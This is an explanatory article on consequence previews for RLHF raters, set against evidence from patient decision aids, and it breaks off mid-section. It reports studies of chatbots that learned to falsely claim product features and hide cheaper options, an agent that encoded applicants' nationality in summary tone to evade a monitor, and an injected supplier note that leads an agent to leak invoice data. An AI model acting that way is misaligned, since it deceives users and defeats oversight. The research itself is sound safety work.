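# Presenting consequence previews to human raters, with lessons from medical decision aids

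## What consequence previews and patient decision aids are

A consequence preview is a forecast of what would follow from an AI system's answer or action, which a person sees before giving a final rating or approval. AI developers use such ratings to train and test their models. Users give approvals when an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, such as sending files or changing settings) asks for permission. Patient decision aids are a similar, older tool in medicine. They are leaflets, videos or web tools that set out the options for a health decision, with their benefits and harms, and help patients weigh them. Researchers have tested decision aids in more than 200 randomised trials. No published study has yet directly compared formats of consequence preview in AI rating, so much of the advice on how to build one has to come from medicine by analogy.

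### Two plans for a software update

Suppose a company has 200 office computers running the same order-handling software. The software's maker has released a new version that closes a security hole. The company asks an AI agent to plan the update, and the agent writes two plans. Plan A updates all 200 machines tonight. Plan B updates ten machines tonight, leaves them running for a week, and then updates the other 190 if nothing has broken. A rater, meaning a person who scores, compares or approves what an AI system produces, has to pick the better plan.

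Plans A and B look about equally good on paper. Both list the right commands in the right order and back up the order database first, but their consequences differ. If the new version clashes with the database, Plan A stops the whole company's orders tomorrow morning, while Plan B stops ten people's work. However, Plan B leaves 190 machines for another week with a known security hole, which attackers can learn about from the release notes.

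### How a rating trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, they use the reward model to score many of the language model's outputs and adjust the language model, here called the trained model, to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

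The usual link between a rater's choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives the plans scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers Plan A at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so picking Plan A for any reason raises the scores of similar plans a little.

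RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert describes as also including training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists. For example, a program can test whether the commands in an update plan run, but not whether the company will be happy with the plan next week.

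The rater can't observe next week either, and has to guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build their account of RLHF on this point: in many settings the worth of an AI's output lies in its consequences in the world, so a rater who judges the output on the spot is really judging a predicted future. In simplified form, the value that a rater sees in a plan is

$$V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \text{plan}) \times u(o)$$

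where *p* is how likely the rater thinks each outcome *o* is under that plan, and *u* is how good or bad that outcome would be. The recorded choice merges the two. One rater may choose Plan A because clashes with databases seem rare, and another because a lost morning of orders seems no great harm. The reward model receives the same signal from both, although the belief about clashes is open to correction by facts and the view about lost orders is not.

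Liang and colleagues call this kind of rating foresight feedback, because it rests on the rater's own guess about what will follow. Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the rater sees a real or simulated outcome. Standard RLHF collects foresight feedback. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this to the method's original design, which asked people for quick comparisons at the time of the interaction, before any delayed effects could appear. Unfinished work raises the same problem. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), people who judge part of a task mentally extend it towards the ending they expect. Some ratings need no forecast, such as checking a sum or deciding which of two poems scans better.

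### What goes into a preview

A preview moves some of the guessing from the rater to a forecaster, the model or process that produces the forecast. The forecaster may be the trained model itself, a separate model, or simply a trial run on a copy of the company's system. Often it is a world model, which predicts what happens next from a situation and an action. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes one for desktop software that, before an action runs, predicts the resulting state of the screen, for instance that a menu will open. The agent uses this forecast to choose its next step. The forecast would be a consequence preview only if a rater saw it.

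One forecaster, the model in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026), takes in a setting, the history so far, a candidate action, a time horizon and a list of outcomes to measure. It returns a small set of possible responses from the other people involved, each with a sample text, a probability and expected values for the listed outcomes. For the software update, a similar preview might cover two outcomes over the coming month, a company-wide stoppage and a break-in. Out of 100 updates like this one, it might show a stoppage in 6 and a break-in in 1 under Plan A, and a stoppage in 1 and a break-in in 3 under Plan B. A preview can also be a single simulated future, told as if it had happened. Liang and colleagues used that form when they trained models on ratings given after simulated outcomes.

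The term "consequence previews" comes from work on teaching people procedures. *Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for pictures and short explanations of what a step makes possible or rules out later. For example, if a learner is about to paint a sun directly onto the background of a digital landscape, the preview shows that moving the sun later would mean erasing and repainting part of the sky, even though the image would look fine at first. Unlike a human rater, the learner is doing the task and has no AI output to judge.

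The closest published idea to a preview for raters is He and Lim's (2026) proposal in *From Control to Foresight*. They object that people who supervise agents approve one step at a time and must imagine what would follow themselves. In their example, a travel agent program proposes a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user would also see a 30% risk of delay on that route and a later flight that costs $50 more without that risk. He and Lim present this as a concept, without an experiment.

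### Where raters would use one

In the software case so far, a rater compares two outputs during training, with a preview beside each, and the choice is used to train the reward model. A mistaken forecast can bias thousands of comparisons in the same direction, and the trained model then learns that bias.

Approving an agent's action is a different task, in which the user sees one action and answers yes or no. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual prompt is inadequate. In their example, a user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so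 nothing in the request reveals the breach. Their alternative screen states the combined effect, which is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The screen does not call this a violation, leaving that judgement to the user.

Existing safeguards for agents resemble consequence previews but don't fully show what an action would lead to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a "plan preview" before high-impact actions, along with step-by-step confirmation and dry runs. A plan preview lists what the agent intends to do. For the software update, it would show "install version 5 on 200 machines", which the rater already knows, but not what happens to the orders in the morning. A dry run is closer to a consequence preview because it produces some of the consequences where they do no harm. Since nobody can approve every step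 of a long task, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, which developers and operators should set by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Consequence previews would fit naturally at these points.

Raters can also use previews when they evaluate a finished model, for example to decide whether it plans updates well enough for release. These ratings aren't used for training, so the model can't learn from them to exploit a flaw in the preview. But the flaw still distorts the evaluation, and a developer can't detect this from the score alone.

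### The parts of a patient decision aid

Decision aids deal with a similar difficulty, because a person must judge now between futures that nobody can see yet. According to Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, an aid must at a minimum describe the health problem, make the decision explicit, give the options with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out which of these matter most to them. Patients use it alongside a conversation with a clinician. Cochrane's 2024 review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, covers 209 trials of aids for 71 decisions. The aids generally left people better informed than usual care did.

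In a herniated disc, the cushion between two vertebrae bulges and may press on a nerve. A decision aid for a patient with this condition first states that the decision is whether to have an operation. It then lists the options, including physiotherapy and waiting, because a patient who hears only about surgery may not realise there is a choice. It also describes the good and bad features of each option, such as relief from pain and the risks of an operation.

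An aid can also include the probability of each outcome, which Stacey and Volk class as optional. It normally gives the probability as a rate in a defined group over a defined time. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes developing diabetes each year. The "100 updates like this one" in the software preview uses the same form, and in both cases someone has to decide which people or updates count as alike.

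Values clarification has no obvious counterpart in AI rating. *Clarifying values* defines it as a method that helps patients facing a specific decision think about how desirable the options or their features are, so that they can identify the option they prefer. For example, a patient might rate the importance of quick pain relief and of avoiding an operation. Some aids include other patients' accounts of how they made the decision, which Stacey and Volk likewise list as optional.

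The two parts belong together because the formula for *V* uses both *p*, which the probabilities inform, and *u*, which values clarification brings out. With the invented figures for the software update, a rater who thinks a stoppage and a break-in are equally bad should choose Plan B, which has 4 bad outcomes in 100 compared with Plan A's 7. If the rater thinks a break-in is more than two and a half times as bad as a stoppage, Plan A is better, even though the forecast is the same. A patient can weigh the outcomes by their own wishes, since they will live with the result, but the rater is judging on behalf of a company and needs to know what the company cares about.

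### The standards body for decision aids

Developers and health authorities use the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) to judge whether a decision aid is sound. A volunteer group of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers has maintained the standards since 2003. Stacey and Volk recall that one motive for the standards was the worry that, without them, people could use decision aids to present biased information. People also struggle to tell which aids are reliable, according to the IPDAS Collaboration's *International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS)* page, which counts over 500 aids available or in development.

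The current version of the standards, IPDAS 5.0, dates from June 2026. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, report a consensus process with 202 participants from 26 countries. It produced seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that it needs to meet to reduce biased decisions, and 54 that might improve its quality. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, list all the criteria. The ten for reducing biased decisions include a balanced display of good and bad features, citations for the evidence, a publication date and a clear statement of who paid for the aid. Three of the ten apply only to screening tests.

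Washington State began certifying decision aids against these criteria in 2016, and clinicians there who use a certified aid gain extra legal protection.

### Two ways a preview can fail

A rater may give the preview too much weight. Suppose the figure of 6 stoppages in 100 comes from updates at companies in general, while this company uses an add-on that the release notes list as incompatible. Without the preview, a rater might have read the notes and spotted the problem, but after seeing the figure, the same rater may stop looking. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull that a previously seen value has on a judgment. Over-reliance means that raters follow AI assistance on cases it gets wrong and do worse on those cases than raters without help. Both can happen even when the forecaster is honest.

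The other failure is shaping the preview to get a better rating. A software vendor could do this on purpose. A trained model that writes its own previews could learn to do it without anyone intending it, because forecasts that play down stoppages get better ratings and training reinforces whatever gets them. Liang and colleagues describe this incentive in ordinary RLHF, where an output can raise the rater's hopes directly. Omissions can shape a preview even when every figure in it is correct. For example, if the preview leaves out break-ins, Plan B looks better on every line shown.

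The more weight raters give to a preview, the more there is to gain from shaping it. People who write patient decision aids can also have a stake in what the reader chooses, which is why an aid has to disclose its funding. But medicine has had less reason to plan for an author that is a model, adjusted by training after every batch of its readers' choices.

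## Deciding whether raters should see consequences at all

Previews cost money to produce and can mislead raters, so a developer should first find out whether ratings go wrong without them. The main evidence that ratings do go wrong comes from Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a variant of RLHF in which the rater learns a simulated outcome of the AI's advice before rating it. Liang and colleagues released this work in 2025 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

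### How immediate ratings reward false hope

A customer wants a TV with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about the cheapest TV, whose resolution isn't in the shop's data. Suppose 30% of such TVs have 8K, and that a TV with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a TV without it −1, and buying nothing 0. These numbers are invented.

If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer believes there is a 30% chance that the TV has 8K. They expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying, so they don't buy and get 0. If the chatbot says the TV has 8K, the customer may be 95% sure that it does and expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying. A customer who rates the answers at this moment would favour the false one by 0.9 to 0, but customers who buy because of it get −0.4 on average.

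Liang and colleagues call the expected 0.9 a foresight value and the −0.4 a hindsight value. With slightly simplified notation, their definitions are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

*z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and *s* is the state of the world, such as whether the TV has 8K. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the utility the customer can expect if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*. Each formula averages this utility over the possible states. The foresight value weights the states by the customer's own beliefs *b*, which the conversation can change. The hindsight value weights them by the probabilities *P* that a world model assigns given information *w*. The developer can keep the conversation out of *w*, which means leaving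 it out of the prompt if the world model is a language model.

Training on foresight ratings reinforces any sentence that raises the customer's hopes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim for it. Under hindsight ratings, the chatbot's answer can still lead the customer to buy the TV (which is why *z* remains in the second formula), but it can't change the resolution that the world model outputs. The false answer now scores −0.4 and the honest one 0.

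Liang and colleagues argue that this works even when the world model is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. Their argument holds for the incentive to influence the forecast, but errors can still change which answer wins. If the world model estimates a 40% chance of 8K, the false answer scores −0.2 and still loses. At 60%, it scores 0.2 and wins. A world model that is too optimistic about every TV therefore rewards false claims, even though no chatbot has tampered with it.

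### The shopping experiment

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated online shop with ten kinds of product. In each scenario the customer can buy one of three items or nothing. Each item has a price and eight features, and the shop's data list each feature as present, absent or not specified. The chatbot has these data. The customer doesn't, and has to ask. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The true utility of the customer's choice is

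$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the item fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable item}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one scenario, TV A costs $1,860 and TV C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. TV B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. Buying C gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as the cheapest TV with 8K, while one trained with simulated hindsight recommended C.

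All the ratings used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played the customer, made the purchases and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. This produced 11,000 preference pairs for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Liang and colleagues kept a further 1,200 scenarios for testing.

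In the immediate condition, the judge compared the two conversations straight away. In the main hindsight condition, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, as opposed to oracle hindsight, where the judge gets all the outcome information. The same Llama-3.1-70B normally served as the world model, but one variation used the small assistant's own model instead.

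The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, the smaller of the two assistants they trained. They used two training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF method, trains the assistant using a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it directly on the recorded preferences, without a reward model. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the judge knew when rating | Average rating | True utility |
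|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Also an outcome from the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Also an outcome from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Also an outcome from the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under PPO with immediate ratings, satisfaction was almost perfect but the customers did very badly. Only a purchase that fails the requirement scores below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something they had said they couldn't use. With simulated hindsight the average was 0.18, only a little better than buying nothing. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

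The result with the assistant's own model as the forecaster matters most for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use. The utility of 0.12 suggests they may not need one, at least when the outcome is as simple as a product feature.

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what immediate ratings had taught the chatbots. They tested Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF, controlling what information the shop's data gave about the feature the customer wanted. When the data didn't specify the feature, the share of answers that claimed it was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the data showed that the item lacked it, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The team also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to the options of a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the problem was more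 a failure to report the truth than confusion about it. If so, a model that gives misleading advice may still make usable forecasts when the developer asks for them separately.

Simulated hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices if it is partial, meaning that it leaves out the items the customer didn't buy. Liang and colleagues report one such failure, in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B for $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight presented A as the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought A and overpaid by $180. A rater who learns only that A's racks adjust has no reason to mark the chatbot down.

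### How 200 people rated the trained chatbots

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with the trained chatbots. Each person was given one of ten scenarios. Half used the Llama-3-8B version trained on immediate ratings, and half used the one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before buying an item or leaving, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

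On the spot, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 for immediate-rating training and 3.69 for hindsight training. The second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, which Liang and colleagues measured through the decision to keep or return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. (Medical trials measure decision regret differently, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

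People who rated the service at the end of the conversation couldn't tell the chatbot that misled them from the one that didn't, but the two chatbots' ratings differed once people knew one more fact. That fact was true and settled the question, whereas a preview of a software update gives only a forecast, which may be wrong.

The people in this study also tested finished chatbots rather than supplying the ratings used to train them. To check the AI judge, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the judge's preferred shop matched the majority's choice in all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a judge that agrees with the majority only 74% of the time would match all ten about one time in twenty. Predicting individuals is harder. In an experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated human buyers and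 matched their actual responses 61.6% of the time.

RLHS gives direct evidence that an AI judge's ratings train a better shopping assistant when the judge sees simulated outcomes before rating, and that people revise their own ratings after real outcomes. The claim that showing people previews would make their ratings train a better assistant is an extrapolation. The experiment also doesn't show how to design the screen, because Liang and colleagues didn't compare ways of displaying an outcome.

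### Earlier work on rating imagined behaviour

People did supply the training ratings in an older line of research, which began with robots and games. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent to learn what is dangerous without doing it. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment behaves, then uses it to make up sequences of behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST trains a reward model on these labels, and the agent uses the reward model to plan its actions.

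ReQueST doesn't pick these imagined sequences at random. It looks for four kinds:

- sequences on which several reward models disagree, because a label there teaches the most;
- sequences that the reward model scores highly, so that the user can catch any that are actually bad;
- sequences that the reward model scores as terrible, so that the user can confirm the danger;
- sequences unlike any the user has labelled before.

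In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap it almost never encountered in training. With ReQueST, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. The "users" were programs that knew the correct labels, so the experiment didn't test whether people would understand the imagined sequences.

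The most informative sequences can be unrealistic. A setting in ReQueST controls how unlikely a sequence may be under the environment model. In the trap task, the agent needed unrealistic sequences to learn about the trap at all. In a car-racing game, realistic ones worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that users can find situations far from normal hard to interpret and label. The designer of a preview for a software update must likewise choose between showing the ordinary week that most companies would have and the rare break-in that the rater most needs to think about.

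Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, where an agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena with a cliff edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, mostly safely, to provide data for a model that generates video of what would happen next. One contractor then spent ten hours rating the generated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

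Training this agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls. When the ratings consisted of three labels instead of a curve, the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

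The ReQueST result shows that people can rate simulated futures well enough to train an agent, but not that seeing the future made their ratings more accurate, because the standard agent learned from the environment's true rewards rather than from people who rated without a simulation. ReQueST also serves a different purpose from a consequence preview, since the rater judges the imagined behaviour itself and has no separate answer or plan whose consequences need predicting.

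### How far ahead a preview has to look

A fall from a cliff happens at once, and a buyer soon notices a missing feature. The consequences of a software update can take weeks, so a preview has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues give a bound on how much is lost by stopping. They define utility as a sum of rewards over time, in which each later step counts for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If the rater sees only the first *N* steps after the decision, the estimated difference in value between two options is off by at most

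$$\varepsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where *r*max and *r*min are the best and worst possible rewards in one step. Take one step as a day, γ as 0.9 and the gap between best and worst as 1. The maximum error is 9 with no days of hindsight, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF, 3.1 with ten days and 0.05 with fifty.

The bound also applies to what the rater chooses, if the rater is noisily rational. Such a rater makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when the difference between the options is larger. If Δ*R* is the true difference in value between Plans A and B, the probability of choosing A lies between

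$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R - \varepsilon_N)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta R + \varepsilon_N)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted for the part of the future the rater can't see, where β measures how consistent the rater is. As *N* grows, the two limits converge, and the rater chooses as if they could see everything.

The assumption about raters is strong because it treats their mistakes as random. A rater who anchors on the first figure on the screen errs in the same direction every time, and a longer preview doesn't correct that. The bound also assumes the displayed outcomes are correct, although forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they go.

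The formula limits only the worst possible error, so an extra day of preview may not help. A one-day preview of the two update plans would show most of the stoppages under Plan A, which happen the next morning, but miss nearly all the break-ins under Plan B, which attackers have a week to carry out. A rater who saw this preview could choose worse than a rater who saw none. The preview should therefore run until the slowest important consequence has had time to appear.

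### The case for keeping outcomes out of training

The strongest published case against hindsight ratings comes from Google DeepMind, in *MONA* by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). They agree that immediate ratings can reward flattery and false optimism, but they worry more about multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired plan spread over several steps. People may miss the plan because each step looks harmless.

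MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) offers a remedy that is almost the opposite of RLHS. An overseer judges how useful each step looks for the future, and the step's reward depends only on that judgement, not on later results. A plan that the overseer would not have approved in advance therefore earns no reward, even if it works.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments uses invented loan applications. An AI agent rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicts the right decision, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant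 than for a Welsh one.

Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed model make the loan decision from the agent's summary, and rewarded the agent according to that decision instead of an overseer's judgement of the summary. This resembles a consequence preview, since it simulates what happens next and rates the step by the outcome. The agent again used the hidden code. They cite this result against hindsight feedback, naming RLHS. For future superhuman systems, they would keep foresight ratings and address flattery in other ways, such as giving people better tools to evaluate each answer.

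The loan case and the shop probably gave opposite results because the loan outcome depends on a model that reads the agent's own text, so the agent can steer it, whereas the shop outcome depends on whether the TV has 8K, which the chatbot can't alter. A dry run of a software update is closer to the loan case, because the agent's scripts run on the test system. Training could favour scripts that switch off the alerts the company uses to count stoppages.

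MONA allows some previews. Farquhar and colleagues let approval draw on AI judges, prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't use observed results of the agent's action. A separate model's forecast based on the update plan would seem to qualify, while the results of a dry run would not. Their objection also concerns training, so it doesn't apply to a user's approval of a single action if that approval never trains a model. They also did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was a better first step.

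Luck also distorts ratings made after an outcome. Under the invented figures for the two plans, a break-in follows Plan B in 3 cases out of 100. A rater who sees one of those cases will mark the plan down, even if it was the better choice. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) states more generally that feedback to AI agents computed only from what happened after an action leaves out whether the agent could have anticipated it. Unlike a single simulated future, a preview that gives probabilities avoids some of this problem.

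### Simulated outcomes since RLHS

No independent group seems to have repeated the RLHS experiment with human raters yet. Most of the related work since then removes the rater. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model predicts what the agent would observe after each possible action, and a second model estimates the chance of finishing the task from there. These estimates serve as training labels for the agent. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes WMRL, a similar system for automated AI research. WMRL rewards proposals according to a language model's prediction of how they would turn out, and corrects the scale of those predictions against real runs at every training step. Such systems make predicted consequences more credible as a training signal, but they provide little evidence about human judgement because a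 computer can measure success in both cases.

*Augur* (2026) reports a test closer to the rater's situation, using a tool that simulates how people would react to a change in a product or policy. Four AI models each judged 50 cases twice, once from the title of the decision alone and once with a simulation of people's reactions added to an otherwise identical prompt. The simulation helped three of the four models and raised the score by 5.5 percentage points on average, just short of the 6-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. The simulation helped most where a model could infer least from the title and was redundant where the answer was already clear.

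That pattern makes sense if a forecast helps only by adding information. A model that simulates an outcome and then judges it may only be repeating information it already had. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out an experiment on this, in which the model that scores an action receives a simulation written by a different model. Similarly, a preview for human raters could just put figures on what they would have guessed anyway, which would make them more confident without giving them new information.

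### When a preview is worth its cost

A developer should show a preview when the outcome is delayed or hidden from the rater, raters predict it badly, and the forecaster predicts it better. No experiment has tested the whole rule, but each part follows from the evidence above.

To check the first condition, the developer can ask whether raters already have the information they need to judge the options. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent's decision depends on simulation if the agent needs a prediction that its input doesn't contain, and otherwise needs only evaluation. For example, an agent choosing between household commands has to predict what each command makes possible, unless the list of options already includes that information. For human raters, choosing an update plan depends on simulation, and judging advice about a person's life often does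 too. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, points out that single-session ratings favour answers that feel supportive at that moment, and that developers rarely measure longer-term effects.

Testing the second and third conditions requires a small trial. The company in the software example could take 100 past updates whose results it knows, remove the results, and ask both the raters and the forecaster to estimate the chance that each update would cause a stoppage. If experienced administrators do as well as the forecaster, the preview only adds cost and a risk of anchoring. They may well do so at a company whose unusual add-ons they know well. To do better than them, a forecaster needs suitable data, such as the training records described in *Software World Models* (2026), each of which pairs one software change with the consequences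 of actually running it.

When the outcome is delayed and raters predict it badly, but no forecaster does better, one easy option is to ask raters to think further ahead without giving them a forecast. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked expert raters to imagine a person following the advice consistently for the next few months. An instruction like this can't anchor raters on a wrong figure, but it also gives them no new information. If the stakes justify the delay, the developer can instead wait for the real outcome and collect the rating then.

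When all three conditions hold, the developer still has to decide whether previews are worth their price. Suppose previews cost $2 per comparison and, over 1,000 comparisons, correct 80 wrong choices but turn 30 right ones wrong. The developer pays $2,000 for a net gain of 50 correct ratings, or $40 each. That may be cheap when raters are comparing update plans that can stop a company's orders for a morning. If adding a second rater without a preview would achieve the same gain for less, the developer should do that instead.

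## What trials of decision aids found on knowledge, choice and regret

Nobody has measured how many human ratings a preview corrects. Medical researchers have measured similar effects for patient decision aids since the 1990s. Cochrane's 2024 review combines 209 of their trials, with 107,698 participants. Each trial gave some people a decision aid and others "usual care", which could mean general information about the condition, a leaflet on an unrelated topic or nothing.

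The table gives the main results. Points are on a scale from 0 to 100. A ratio is the share of people with the outcome in the aid groups divided by the share in the usual-care groups, so 2 would mean the share was twice as large in the aid groups. The interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well, and the last column shows how much confidence the reviewers had in the result.

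| Measure | Effect of an aid | 95% interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +11.9 points | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of risk | ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Choice matches informed values | ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed | −10.0 points | −12.3 to −7.7 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values | −7.9 points | −9.7 to −6.0 | 55 | High |
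| Leaving the decision to the clinician | ratio 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Decision regret | −1.2 points | −3.1 to 0.6 | 22 | High |

### Knowledge and the perception of risk

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017), the previous edition of the review, covers 105 trials and describes the measures in more detail. It reports that researchers based the knowledge tests on information in the aid. People given usual care answered 57% of the questions correctly on average, and people given an aid answered 70% correctly. The gain was statistically significant in 46 of the 52 trials that the reviewers could combine. Such a test shows that people read the aid and remembered it, at least for a short time. It doesn't measure useful things that people given usual care learned elsewhere.

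A person perceives a risk accurately if their estimate of its likelihood agrees with the scientific evidence about similar people. Stacey and colleagues put the share who did so under usual care at 269 in 1,000. Applying the 2024 ratio of 1.94 to that rate gives about 520 in 1,000 with a decision aid. Nearly half of the people with an aid would still misjudge the risk, often when the aid gave them the correct figure.

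Researchers usually mark answers to knowledge questions against the evidence in the aid. The scores therefore measure how well people absorb an aid's figures, and people would probably absorb wrong figures too. If a preview of the software update gives a 6 in 100 chance of a stoppage, the medical trials suggest that more raters will come to believe that figure. Whether this makes them more accurate depends on how accurate the forecast is.

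Stacey and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which decision aids improved risk perception most where few people had perceived the risks accurately beforehand. This is another reason to test raters without a preview first.

### Feeling informed and choosing by one's values

Decisional conflict is a person's uncertainty about which course to take. Researchers usually measure it with the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with 16 statements. Scores range from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Stacey and colleagues note that people who score 25 or less tend to follow through on their decisions, while people who score above 38 tend to delay. The results for feeling uninformed and feeling unclear about values come from parts of this scale.

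In these trials, people knew more and also felt better informed, because the information in the aids was mostly accurate. A fluent preview with a wrong forecast could make raters feel better informed while their ratings got worse, so a developer shouldn't treat raters' confidence as evidence that a preview works.

The match between choice and values is the outcome closest to a preview's purpose, and also the hardest to interpret. Most of the trials that Stacey and colleagues combined measured it by whether people made an informed choice, meaning that they scored above the midpoint on a knowledge test, had a clear attitude to the option, and acted in line with that attitude. For example, a woman who dislikes the idea of having a screening test and declines it has made an informed choice only if she also knows the main facts about the test.

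Because the measure includes knowledge, an aid can improve the result without bringing anyone's choice closer to their values. Suppose 60% of people in both groups choose in line with their attitudes, while 50% of the usual-care group and 85% of the aid group pass the knowledge test. If passing the test is unrelated to choosing consistently, 30% of the usual-care group and 51% of the aid group have made an informed choice. The ratio is 1.7, almost the same as Cochrane's 1.75.

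The 2017 evidence suggests that much of the measured improvement in the match between values and choice comes from counting knowledge as part of that match. Stacey and colleagues found no overall difference between decision aids and usual care in the six trials that measured the match without counting knowledge, although in one of them it improved faster at first with an aid. Decision aids clearly teach people facts, but the evidence that they help people apply their own values is much weaker.

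### Which options people chose

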